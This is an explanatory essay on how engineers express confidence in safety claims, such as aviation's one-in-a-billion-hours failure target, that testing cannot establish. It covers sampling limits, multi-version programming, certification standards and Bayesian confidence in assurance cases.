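# Subjective confidence in safety claims that cannot be established by sampling

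## What a safety claim says and where sampling stops

A safety claim states that a system has a specified safety property in a specified use. One of the best-known examples, from civil aviation, is that a given function of an airliner, such as flight control, fails catastrophically less than once in a billion (10^9) flight hours. Engineers check many safety claims by sampling, which means running the system repeatedly and counting the failures. They cannot check this one that way before the aircraft carries passengers, because the test would take more than a hundred thousand years on a single aircraft. Regulators therefore have to approve or reject the aircraft without the results of such a test.

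An assessor can express confidence in such a claim as a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly they believe the claim, given what they know. Some engineers would not assign a number to a claim that testing cannot establish. Others calculate only the worst case that their stated beliefs allow, keep a separate account of what they don't know, or try to remove doubts one by one without calculating anything. All these approaches start from the same arithmetic of testing.

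The wording of the aviation claim follows *System Design and Analysis* (2024), published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners in the United States. A "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody should expect one during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. The corresponding average probability is on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour.

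The figure comes from a rough calculation made in the 1960s. The British authority that certified Concorde assumed that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left a budget of one per ten million hours for all system failures. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which comes to 10^-9 per hour. The FAA adds that meeting the number is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Still, the number is not unreasonably strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a function fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a one in ten chance of at least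 one such failure, and that function is one of many on board.

A failure rate per hour suits a system that works continuously. A system that sits idle until something else goes wrong is better measured by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails the next time it is called on to act. The standard example is the computer system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Littlewood (2000) reports in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the original target was a pfd of 10^-4, or one failure in 10,000 demands. The experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported only 10^-3, which proved sufficient after engineers re-examined the safety of the wider plant. Choosing a measure takes some judgment. Flight control, for example, is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may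 describe the risk better than a rate per hour.

### What a run without failures shows

If a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands, it passes n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates that a bug that appears in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs. If a bug appears in 1% of runs, a tester needs 458 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%.

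Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the number of trials needed for any p, n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. This is the usual rule for 95% statistical confidence that the failure probability is at most p. For a threshold of 10^-9, which *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) works through, the rule requires three billion trials without a failure. If the threshold is per hour instead of per trial, it requires three billion hours without a failure.

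For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which gives Littlewood's figures of about 4,600 failure-free demands for a pfd of 10^-3 and 46,000 for 10^-4. A test of 46,000 demands is large but feasible, and engineers ran one of that size on the Sizewell software.

The 95% means that if the system were worse than the bound, a clean run this long would occur less than one time in twenty. This describes the test procedure and does not mean that the claim is 95% likely to be true. An assessor who wants to know how strongly to believe the claim needs something more.

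Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked a more direct question: after t0 hours without failure, how likely are another t hours without failure? If the system has a constant failure rate λ, it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). But the assessor doesn't know λ and can only hold beliefs about it. An assessor's probabilities before taking a piece of evidence into account are the prior, and those after are the posterior. To represent someone with no other information, they gave every value of λ the same prior weight. After t0 clean hours the posterior weight on each value is t0·e^(−λt0), and averaging the survival probability over those weights gives

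t0 / (t0 + t).

When t equals t0, the answer is one half, so n hours without failure make another n hours without failure only about 50% likely. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion such hours, which would take about 114,000 years with one copy of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

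The same posterior also reproduces the earlier rule, since it puts 95% of its probability on failure rates below 3/t0. Bayesian and frequentist statistics agree here, which suggests that the problem is a shortage of evidence rather than the choice of method.

Littlewood and Strigini call their flat prior rather unrealistic, and one can object that nobody assesses a flight-control system in total ignorance. So they also considered an assessor with real prior beliefs. This assessor had to reach 50% confidence that the system would survive a million hours, after seeing it run for a thousand hours without failure. In one of their solutions, the assessor had to start at 45.8%, so the test added only about four percentage points. Other priors in the same family required the assessor to start even closer to 50%.

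### Four obstacles to sampling

Rarity is the obstacle that shows up in the arithmetic, and it is severe. Over its lifetime an aircraft type may make 10^8 to 10^9 flights, while the flight tests before certification might supply only about 10^3, by the estimate in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, puts the practical limit of testing at a pfd of around 10^-3, with 10^-4 possible but very expensive. The faults themselves can be tiny. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. (Developers of automated cars run into the same shortage, counted in miles.)

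More running time could, in principle, overcome the problem of rarity, but not the problem of tests that don't resemble real use. The formula (1 − p)^n applies when test demands arrive the way real ones do, and a program has no reliability apart from the setting in which people use it. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and Littlewood knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The tests in the original evaluation at Sizewell were intensive but not statistically representative of the demands the reactor would make, so nobody could estimate a pfd from them. The statistical testing came after licensing.

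A related weakness of the formula is that it assumes the tests are independent. If they are nearly identical, a thousand successes may provide little more evidence than one. An assessor then needs other evidence to rule out the more pessimistic explanations for seeing no failures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops this point in detail.

The system also usually changes during testing. When a test reveals a fault, engineers fix it and then go on testing a slightly different program. One response is to plot the improvement and extrapolate. Littlewood gives figures for a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, 6,380 seconds of testing had brought the estimated mean time to the next failure up to 289 seconds. After 130 failures, 74,364 seconds of testing had brought it to 1,054 seconds. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold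 but the estimated mean time less than fourfold, because the faults that cause frequent failures get fixed first and the rare ones remain.

For a safety system, a worse problem with the extrapolation is that the latest fix may have introduced a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. The conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. A team that found a fault on demand 45,000 of a 46,000-demand test would restart the count from zero after fixing it.

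Finally, some events happen only once. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) use the example of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, where it was uncertain whether he was in the building and whether the raid would succeed. No one could stage that raid a hundred times and count the outcomes. The first landing of a new spacecraft on another planet is similar. Engineers can simulate the landing as often as they like, but they must again ask whether the simulation resembles the real thing. They can also look at earlier landings, but somebody has to judge how similar those were, and that judgment does not come from sampling.

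The obstacles are worth treating separately because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Running a thousand copies in parallel eases the shortage of hours, but if all the copies run in the wrong conditions, the additional evidence is still the wrong kind.

### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

The raid also involves two kinds of uncertainty. Bin Laden either was or wasn't in the compound, and the planners did not know which. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Whether a helicopter would fail that night looks more like aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the world.

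Rushby uses a coin to explain the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Even if you know the coin's probability of landing heads, you can't predict exactly how many heads will come up in 100 tosses, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If you don't know the coin's bias, your uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, and you can reduce it by tossing the coin or by finding out how its maker produced it.

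Both kinds of uncertainty affect a single toss, and together they can make one toss informative about the next, which neither does alone. Suppose the coin lands heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and you think the two equally likely. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the higher bias becomes more likely, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 62.5%. Someone who knew the bias would treat the tosses as independent, but for you they are dependent because each result is evidence about the bias. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn that engineers who mislabel their uncertainties can miss this kind of dependence.

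Software fits the same pattern, though less obviously. A program that shuts down a reactor either contains a fault that some combination of sensor readings would trigger or does not, and this was settled when the programmers finished their work. If the fault is there, the program will fail every time that combination occurs. Unlike some engineers, Littlewood thinks probability still applies, because nobody can predict when the triggering readings will arrive. That uncertainty is aleatory, while uncertainty about whether the program contains the fault, and how large a set of readings would trigger it, is epistemic.

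Dependence between aircraft matters when assessing a whole fleet. Suppose an assessor gives a 1% chance to a design fault that makes every aircraft of a type fail at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, and a 99% chance to there being no fault at all. The average failure rate is 10^-9 per hour, the same as for a fleet in which each aircraft fails at that rate. But under the assessor's assumptions, either every aircraft has the fault or none does, and if they have it, the fleet's failure rate is a hundred times the average.

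Structural engineers often separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a two-layer model. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the inner layer holds the chance variation and the outer layer holds subjective probabilities about the numbers that govern it. In one of its examples, a structure's strength averages 50 units and its load averages 20, both with some random spread. If the engineer knows the averages and spreads exactly, the chance of failure is about 0.27%. An engineer who has to estimate them from limited data gets a range of possible failure probabilities, some more believable than others.

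Li and colleagues write as though aleatory uncertainty belongs to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen instead call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, so the same uncertainty can be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) gives the example of a coin toss, which is usually treated as pure chance but becomes a gap in knowledge for someone with a good enough physical model of the coin's flight.

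Their account seems better for software. If an engineer had a list of every sensor reading the reactor will ever produce, they could look up whether a fault would be triggered instead of assigning it a "chance". The label is still useful because it shows where further study could help, as long as the engineer first says which model it belongs to.

### Probability as frequency and as belief

All this reflects an old disagreement about what a probability is. Frequentists, as Fox and Ulkumen put it, treat probability as the stable frequency of an event in the long run, and Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. The two readings rarely give different numbers for coin tosses, but they differ over a sentence such as "there is a 10% probability that this program contains a dangerous fault". There is only one program, and it either has the fault or doesn't, so it is unclear what the 10% would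 be a frequency of.

Rushby suggests that frequentists can interpret the 10% as the share of programs containing a fault among all those that comparable teams might have written for the same problem, with the same amount of checking. This is coherent, but nobody has that collection of programs, and what goes into it depends on what one counts as comparable. A Bayesian can say more simply that 10% is how strongly the assessor believes the program contains a fault, though two assessors may look at the same facts and give different numbers.

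A Bayesian assessor must use Bayes' rule to update the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence, and may not change it at will. Under this rule, the posterior probability of the hypothesis is its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence.

For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault and assign the other 10% to a single possible fault that would make it fail on one demand in a thousand. The program then passes 1,000 demands. It was certain to pass them all if it had no fault, and had a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, of doing so if it had the fault. The overall probability of the clean run is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 0.937, and the assessor's confidence that the program has no fault rises to 0.9 / 0.937, or about 96%.

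The result depends heavily on how often the suspected fault would show itself. Here is the same calculation, with the same prior and the same 1,000 clean demands, for faults of different sizes:

| Failure probability per demand, if the fault is there | Chance of 1,000 clean demands despite the fault | Confidence that there is no fault, after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.00004 | 99.9995% |
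| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 96% |
| 1 in a million | 0.999 | 90.01% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999999 | 90.00001% |

In the last row, the test has almost no effect, and the assessor's confidence remains at the initial 90%. A real assessor would spread belief over many more than two scenarios, but if the worrying faults are rare enough, nearly all the final confidence still comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants to be very confident after a modest test must already be very confident before it, and they insist that this prior confidence needs a scientific foundation.

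Engineers set out that foundation in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. When the claim is about safety, they call the argument a safety case. In the form Bloomfield and Rushby describe, the case divides a top claim into subclaims that support it, and divides those in turn, until every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. Evidence can be a test result, a mathematical proof about the code, or the record of a design review.

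Engineers might split the claim that a flight-control system is safe into subclaims for each hazard, for example, that it handles the loss of a sensor or a power failure. These subclaims establish the top claim only if the list of hazards is complete. The engineers record that condition in the case as a sideclaim, a statement of when the subclaims support the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby would back the sideclaim with evidence that the team diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Some engineers and regulators decline to turn such evidence into a figure like 90%.

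## The case for giving no number to a claim that cannot be tested

Engineers can decline to give a failure rate without thinking the software is unsafe. They object that the figure looks like a measurement. If a manufacturer says that a pump fails once in 10,000 hours, a sceptic can run some pumps and count the failures. If it says that its flight software fails once in a billion hours, and the true rate is once in ten million, the sceptic would have to run one copy for over a thousand years before expecting to see a failure. Nobody can catch the mistake before the aircraft enters service, yet the figure is used in the same safety calculation as the pump's and looks equally reliable.

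In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 look back at their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect are "dead set against" giving numbers to claims that cannot be tested. These practitioners think that demanding a number wastes resources and tempts engineers to delude themselves. They would rather see better ways of building and checking software, without a number for the result.

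### Three routes to the number

The most detailed argument for giving no number is in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli. They examined the ways an engineer might try to establish such a number by experiment.

Direct testing would take too long, as the previous section explained. Butler and Finelli take a required failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, and even with 10,000 copies on test, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

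A possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the improvement as programmers remove bugs, as in Littlewood's command and control example. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs, and its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line. A flight-control program that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the line stays straight, it reaches that level after 23 bugs have been removed.

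However, the programmers have to find those bugs first. The 23rd bug would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, or once in 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that the line continues far beyond the data.

Butler and Finelli concede an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control is very different, though a reactor shutdown system is closer. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap, fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the test equipment, particularly whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

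The remaining route is redundancy, which works well for hardware. Suppose three teams each write a version of the program, each version fails once in a million executions, and the system follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If the versions fail independently, each of the three pairs fails together with probability 10^-6 × 10^-6, so the total is about 3 × 10^-12 per execution. At one execution a second, that is about 10^-8 per hour. The engineer would only have to test each version for a few weeks.

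All of this depends on the versions failing independently. If they don't, the same three versions could have a failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. The engineer then has to measure the chance that two versions fail together. In an extremely reliable system that chance must be extremely small, so the engineer faces the original testing problem again.

In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Experiments can therefore refute independence when joint failures are frequent enough to observe, but they can't confirm it at the level that matters.

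### Programs written separately that fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this assumption at observable failure rates. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other and accepted a version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

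Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when the computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking the angle they form, but forgot that the points are in line when the angle is either zero or 180 degrees.

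Littlewood and Strigini expect joint failures even from teams that have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on no others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, because all their failures fall among the hard inputs.

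Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize from short programs (327 to 1,004 lines) written for a single application, and they did not conclude that extra versions are useless. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, cite a later analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions would be five to nine times as reliable, on average, as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the gain would have been several hundredfold. So redundancy still helps, but multiplying the versions' failure probabilities does not give the size of the benefit.

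The question has become practical again because language models have made additional versions cheap. Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with them. Slightly varying the working conditions may not make the versions independent, since Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

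### Evidence from outside the test

An engineer can also cite how the team built the program as evidence. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence each kind of indirect evidence could support, and their conclusions were discouraging.

If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2) for someone who started out ignorant of how good the method is. After ten successes out of ten, the next product therefore has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is too favorable to most methods, because developers rarely know whether their earlier products met a target as strict as 10^-9.

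A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real ones. The proof may also contain an error, and finding one would not show whether the program's failure rate is high or low.

Improving a trusted product in small steps works well in much of engineering. In some large programs, though, a new fix eventually becomes as likely to make things worse as better. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence. Littlewood and Strigini favoured doing this with Bayes' rule, but they expected the improvement to fall well short of what the strictest targets require.

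Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, advises giving up claims of accident rates far below one per million hours. He argues that if testing adds so little confidence, almost all of it has to exist beforehand, and he asks where it could come from. He says good practice leaves up to one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best result he knew of was one per 25,000 lines, on a smart-card project of 100,000 lines, or about four defects in the finished product. He adds that when someone claims such a low accident rate, he and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and always find some.

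Ladkin's figures are a good reason to doubt that a large program is free of faults. They are weaker evidence about its failure rate, because a fault triggered only by a very unusual combination of inputs may never cause a failure. A program with four such faults could meet the target, though its developers would have no way to show it.

Daniels and Tudor also object that the usual statistical formulas assume a program has the same chance of success every time it runs, which is false for many programs. A program that mishandles the overflow of a 16-bit counter can work 65,535 times in a row and then fail on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016 will run for 35,040 hours without failure, then fail on 29 February 2020. These are good reasons to distrust a formula with a constant failure rate. They are weaker reasons to reject subjective probability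 in general, since an assessor can estimate how likely a hidden date fault is.

### What aviation regulators ask for instead

Civil aviation already does roughly what the opponents of numbers want, at least for software. Under DO-178C, a standard the industry body RTCA published in 2011, the developer assesses how serious a software failure could be and assigns a level from A to E, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Each level has objectives, such as tracing requirements through to the code and testing against them, which become more demanding towards Level A.

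No failure probability comes with the level. In a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, the drafters wrote that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". (Ladkin writes as though the previous edition, DO-178B, required a demonstrated rate of one in a billion hours, but that figure comes from the guidance for aircraft systems.)

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the American rule, and the accompanying guidance circular kept 10^-9 per hour as the figure for an "extremely improbable" failure. The European wording, which the training firm Sassofia (2024) reproduces, is almost the same. The FAA intends the numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable".

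The FAA treats design mistakes, which it calls errors, separately from failures. It expects manufacturers of complex systems to address errors through "development assurance", planned work to find and correct them until confidence is adequate. In a reply to Airbus, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, said that for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, for example Level A. Engineers therefore calculate the probability that a valve sticks but follow a list of objectives to address coding mistakes, and the regulator accepts both as meeting the same requirement.

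Littlewood and Strigini objected to this in 1993, arguing that if 10^-9 comes from an analysis of the risk to passengers, it has to cover every cause of failure, including bad design. In a summary that some readers called a caricature, they said that regulators require a very low probability, admit that nobody can prove it, and then certify by some other, insufficient method.

Attaching numbers to the lists of practices doesn't solve the problem, because the critics object to numbers that nobody has derived from evidence. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, pairs each of its levels with a range of failure rates. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still disagreed about what failure rate a developer could claim after following a level's practices.

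### Approval as a statement of belief

By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini had seen people use their argument for two opposite purposes. Some wanted to drop the numbers and replace current practice with something better. Others said that since nobody can demonstrate 10^-9, the aviation standard had been right not to ask for it. Deciding between them means asking which practices make a low accident rate more likely, which is a question about probability. The same question comes up in the regulations. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), its guidance on airborne software, lets a developer use another method if it ensures "an equivalent level of software safety". It is hard to see how anyone could judge equivalence without some view of how safe each method makes the software.

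Approving an aircraft also implies a belief about how often it will fail. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years accumulates roughly 10^8 hours. An official who expected one catastrophic failure per million hours would expect about a hundred in total, and could not reasonably sign. The official who signs must therefore believe that the rate is much lower, but nobody can criticise that belief if it is never stated. If the official says "I am 90% sure that it fails less than once in ten million hours", a colleague can respond by naming a hazard that the official forgot. It is harder to know what would count against "the software meets Level A", except a missed objective.

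An opponent of numbers can reply that the official's signature shows only a rough judgment that the risk is acceptable, and that writing it as 10^-9 adds precision the official never had. That seems right about a single number, but Littlewood and Strigini now recommend two, a bound on the failure rate and the assessor's confidence in that bound. An assessor might be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours and only 60% confident that it fails less than once in a billion. They consider it a benefit of the method if the confidence in the stricter bound is embarrassingly low. They also deny having set a universal limit on what engineers can claim, though other authors often attribute to them a limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence someone can collect about it.

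The worry about self-delusion remains, because a low confidence figure is useful only if somebody is free to act on it. Butler and Finelli saw two choices, relaxing the requirement or no longer expecting experiments to confirm it, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini are more willing to relax it, at least for a system's first years in service, and to treat the decision openly as one about acceptable risk. British nuclear guidelines drafted in 1991 did something similar by capping the claim for safety-critical software at a probability of failure on demand of 10^-4, which pushes designers towards separate backup systems. The requirements for whole protection systems have nevertheless become stricter, from 10^-7 for Sizewell B's to 10^-9 by 2011 for the one proposed for a new British reactor.

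### What the record of airliners supports

Defenders of the aviation approach can point to its safety record. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor. They report that in that time investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner in passenger service to software that was developed to the standard and failed to implement its requirements. They conclude that the standard has been sufficient.

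The record is better evidence than any test before certification could provide. If each aircraft flies about 3,000 hours a year, a fleet of that size flies about 80 million hours a year and passes a billion in just over twelve years. By the rule of three from the previous section, a billion hours without such a loss would support a rate below about three per billion hours for all the software on board combined. The calculation is rough, since many of the aircraft flew with older software, but it makes a high average rate hard to believe.

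The phrase "failed to implement its requirements", however, excludes failures caused by wrong requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The software met its requirements, but they were wrong for that landing. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in the same category and call requirements the weak link. A claim that a function fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours has to cover these cases too.

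It is also unclear how much of the credit belongs to the standard. The same aircraft had backup systems and trained pilots, many of their designs changed only gradually from earlier ones, and no comparable fleet flew without the standard.

A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Daniels and Tudor themselves warn against trusting an individual program on its service history, because conditions change without anyone noticing. But they rely on service history when they vouch for the standard, and applying that history to a new aircraft requires judging how closely its software and use resemble those of earlier aircraft.

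## Confidence as probability spread over scenarios

An engineer who judges that a new aircraft resembles earlier ones could be wrong, for example because the new software contains a fault the old software lacked, or because airlines fly the aircraft in conditions the earlier fleet rarely met. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in terms of such possibilities.

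The assessor starts with a possibility space, which is the set of scenarios that settle whether a claim is true and that fit the background knowledge, meaning the facts and assumptions the assessor takes as given. The assessor gives each scenario a subjective probability, and these add up to 1. Confidence in the claim is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is true. Doubt is the total probability of the scenarios in which it is false, or 1 minus confidence. A concern is one specific scenario in which the claim is false.

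One example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging code that programmers have switched off. Engineers consider such code hazardous because a fault might make it run, with unpredictable effects. Suppose an assessor thinks it 60% likely that the program contains none, and has four concerns, each with a probability of 10%: old debugging code, a routine that nothing calls any more, code for a sensor that the aircraft no longer carries, and unused parts of a purchased library. If we assume for simplicity that the program contains at most one of these, confidence is 0.6 and the four probabilities add up to a doubt of 0.4.

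This calculation involves no sampling, because the space contains descriptions rather than programs that could be drawn from it. One of the five descriptions fits the program. Bloomfield and Rushby call the space "a space of possibilities, not a population from which we sample". Test results or records from similar programs can still change the assessor's probabilities.

### Three numbers from one search

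Now suppose engineers search the program for the first three kinds of unreachable code, using a method that cannot miss any, and find none. There are three ways to turn this result into a number, and each gives a different answer.

In their search, the engineers have removed concerns that account for 0.3 out of an original doubt of 0.4, a share of 0.75.

Under Bayes' rule, the assessor removes the excluded scenarios and rescales the others so that they add up to 1 again, which is called conditioning. Confidence becomes 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The remaining concern also grows, from 10% to about 14%, because it is rescaled too.

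Finally, the assessor could move the removed 0.3 over to "true", which gives 0.9.

Bloomfield and Rushby state a rule for such cases: "When we remove x% of doubt, we gain x% in confidence." If x% means percentage points, then removing 75% of the doubt when confidence is 60% removes 30 points of doubt and raises confidence to 90%. x% can't mean a share of the doubt, because the same step would then add 75 points and bring confidence to 135%.

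Their diagrams would give yet another answer here, 0.75. Each diagram is a rectangle representing all the concerns about a claim, with the ones that the evidence eliminates shaded. The shaded area is the confidence. The diagrams and the rule agree only if the assessor starts with no confidence, so that the concerns make up the whole space. But an assessor who gives the claim a probability of zero can't raise it by conditioning, however many concerns the evidence excludes.

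The table shows what happens when evidence rules out three quarters of the doubt, for assessors who start from different levels of confidence.

| Confidence before the search | Share of doubt removed | Confidence after conditioning | Confidence if the removed probability moves to "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| 10% | 75% | 31% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 99% | 75% | 99.748% | 99.750% |

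Conditioning is the right choice after a search like this one. Bloomfield and Rushby call Bayes' theorem the principal method for updating beliefs, and they define confidence in a claim that rests directly on evidence as its probability given that evidence. Neither their diagrams nor their rule gives that probability. The rule always overstates confidence, but only slightly when the initial doubt is small, as the last row shows. The diagrams can mislead more seriously. An assessor who began at 10% confidence should end at 31%, but the shaded area would suggest 75%.

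Moving the probability is correct when engineers change the program instead of only inspecting it. Suppose they run a tool that deletes any code of the first three kinds and doesn't report whether it found any. The assessor has learned nothing about what the program used to contain, but the claim about the present program is now true in every scenario except the last, so confidence in it is 0.9.

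The same figure is right for an assessor who knows that the engineers will search for unreachable code and delete any they find, but has not yet heard the result. There is a 70% chance that they find none, which leaves confidence at 0.86, and a 30% chance that they find and delete the one piece, which raises confidence to 1. The average is 0.9. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the engineers ruled out each concern by searching or removed it by changing the system.

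Real searches also miss things. If this one has a 90% chance of catching each of the three kinds, a clean result cuts the weight of those concerns to a tenth, and confidence rises only to 0.6 / 0.73, or about 82%.

### Bets that cannot all be fair

People used probability to express belief about single cases long before assurance cases existed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *Subjective Probability: The Real Thing* (2004). Jeffrey built on the work of Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who in the 1930s defined a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept.

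An assessor who is 60% confident that the program contains no unreachable code should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it contains none. Suppose the same assessor would also pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the program does contain such code. A bookmaker could then sell them both tickets for $1.10 and pay out exactly $1 either way. De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of bets guarantees a loss, and showed that coherent prices follow the rules of probability.

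A similar argument supports conditioning. Suppose the assessor plans to be 90% confident in the claim if the search finds nothing. Before the search, they should be willing to pay 90 cents for a $1 ticket on the claim, with a refund if the search finds something. A bookmaker sells them that ticket and pays them 60 cents for an ordinary $1 ticket on the claim. The bookmaker also pays them 27 cents for a promise of 90 cents if the search finds something, which is a fair price for a 30% chance.

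If the search finds something, the assessor gets the refund but owes 90 cents, having taken in 87. If it finds nothing, the two tickets on the claim cancel out, and the assessor has paid 90 cents and taken in 87. The assessor loses three cents either way. If they had planned on 0.6 / 0.7 instead, the bookmaker would have no guaranteed profit.

Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent, so an assessor who is 99% confident for no good reason can be as coherent as a careful one. The betting argument also requires a way to settle the bet. Someone could settle a bet about the program by inspecting every line, but nobody could ever settle a bet that a function fails less than once in a billion hours. De Finetti wanted bets to concern observable events, so an assessor of flight software would have to bet on something like the number of failures in the fleet's first ten years.

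The numbers can also be defined without money. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons and ask how sure you are of drawing number 632 or lower. They call that degree of confidence "probability 0.632", and anyone can compare their confidence in a claim with it. Words are less reliable than numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people involved in the decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs understood "fair chance" differently.

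### Scenarios, frequencies and background knowledge

Kaplan and Garrick's main aim was to define risk. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it gives the same value to a one in a million chance of killing a thousand people and a one in a thousand chance of killing one person, which are clearly different situations.

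Bloomfield and Rushby's account keeps the scenarios and their probabilities. It can leave out the measure of damage because the claim already defines what counts as a failure.

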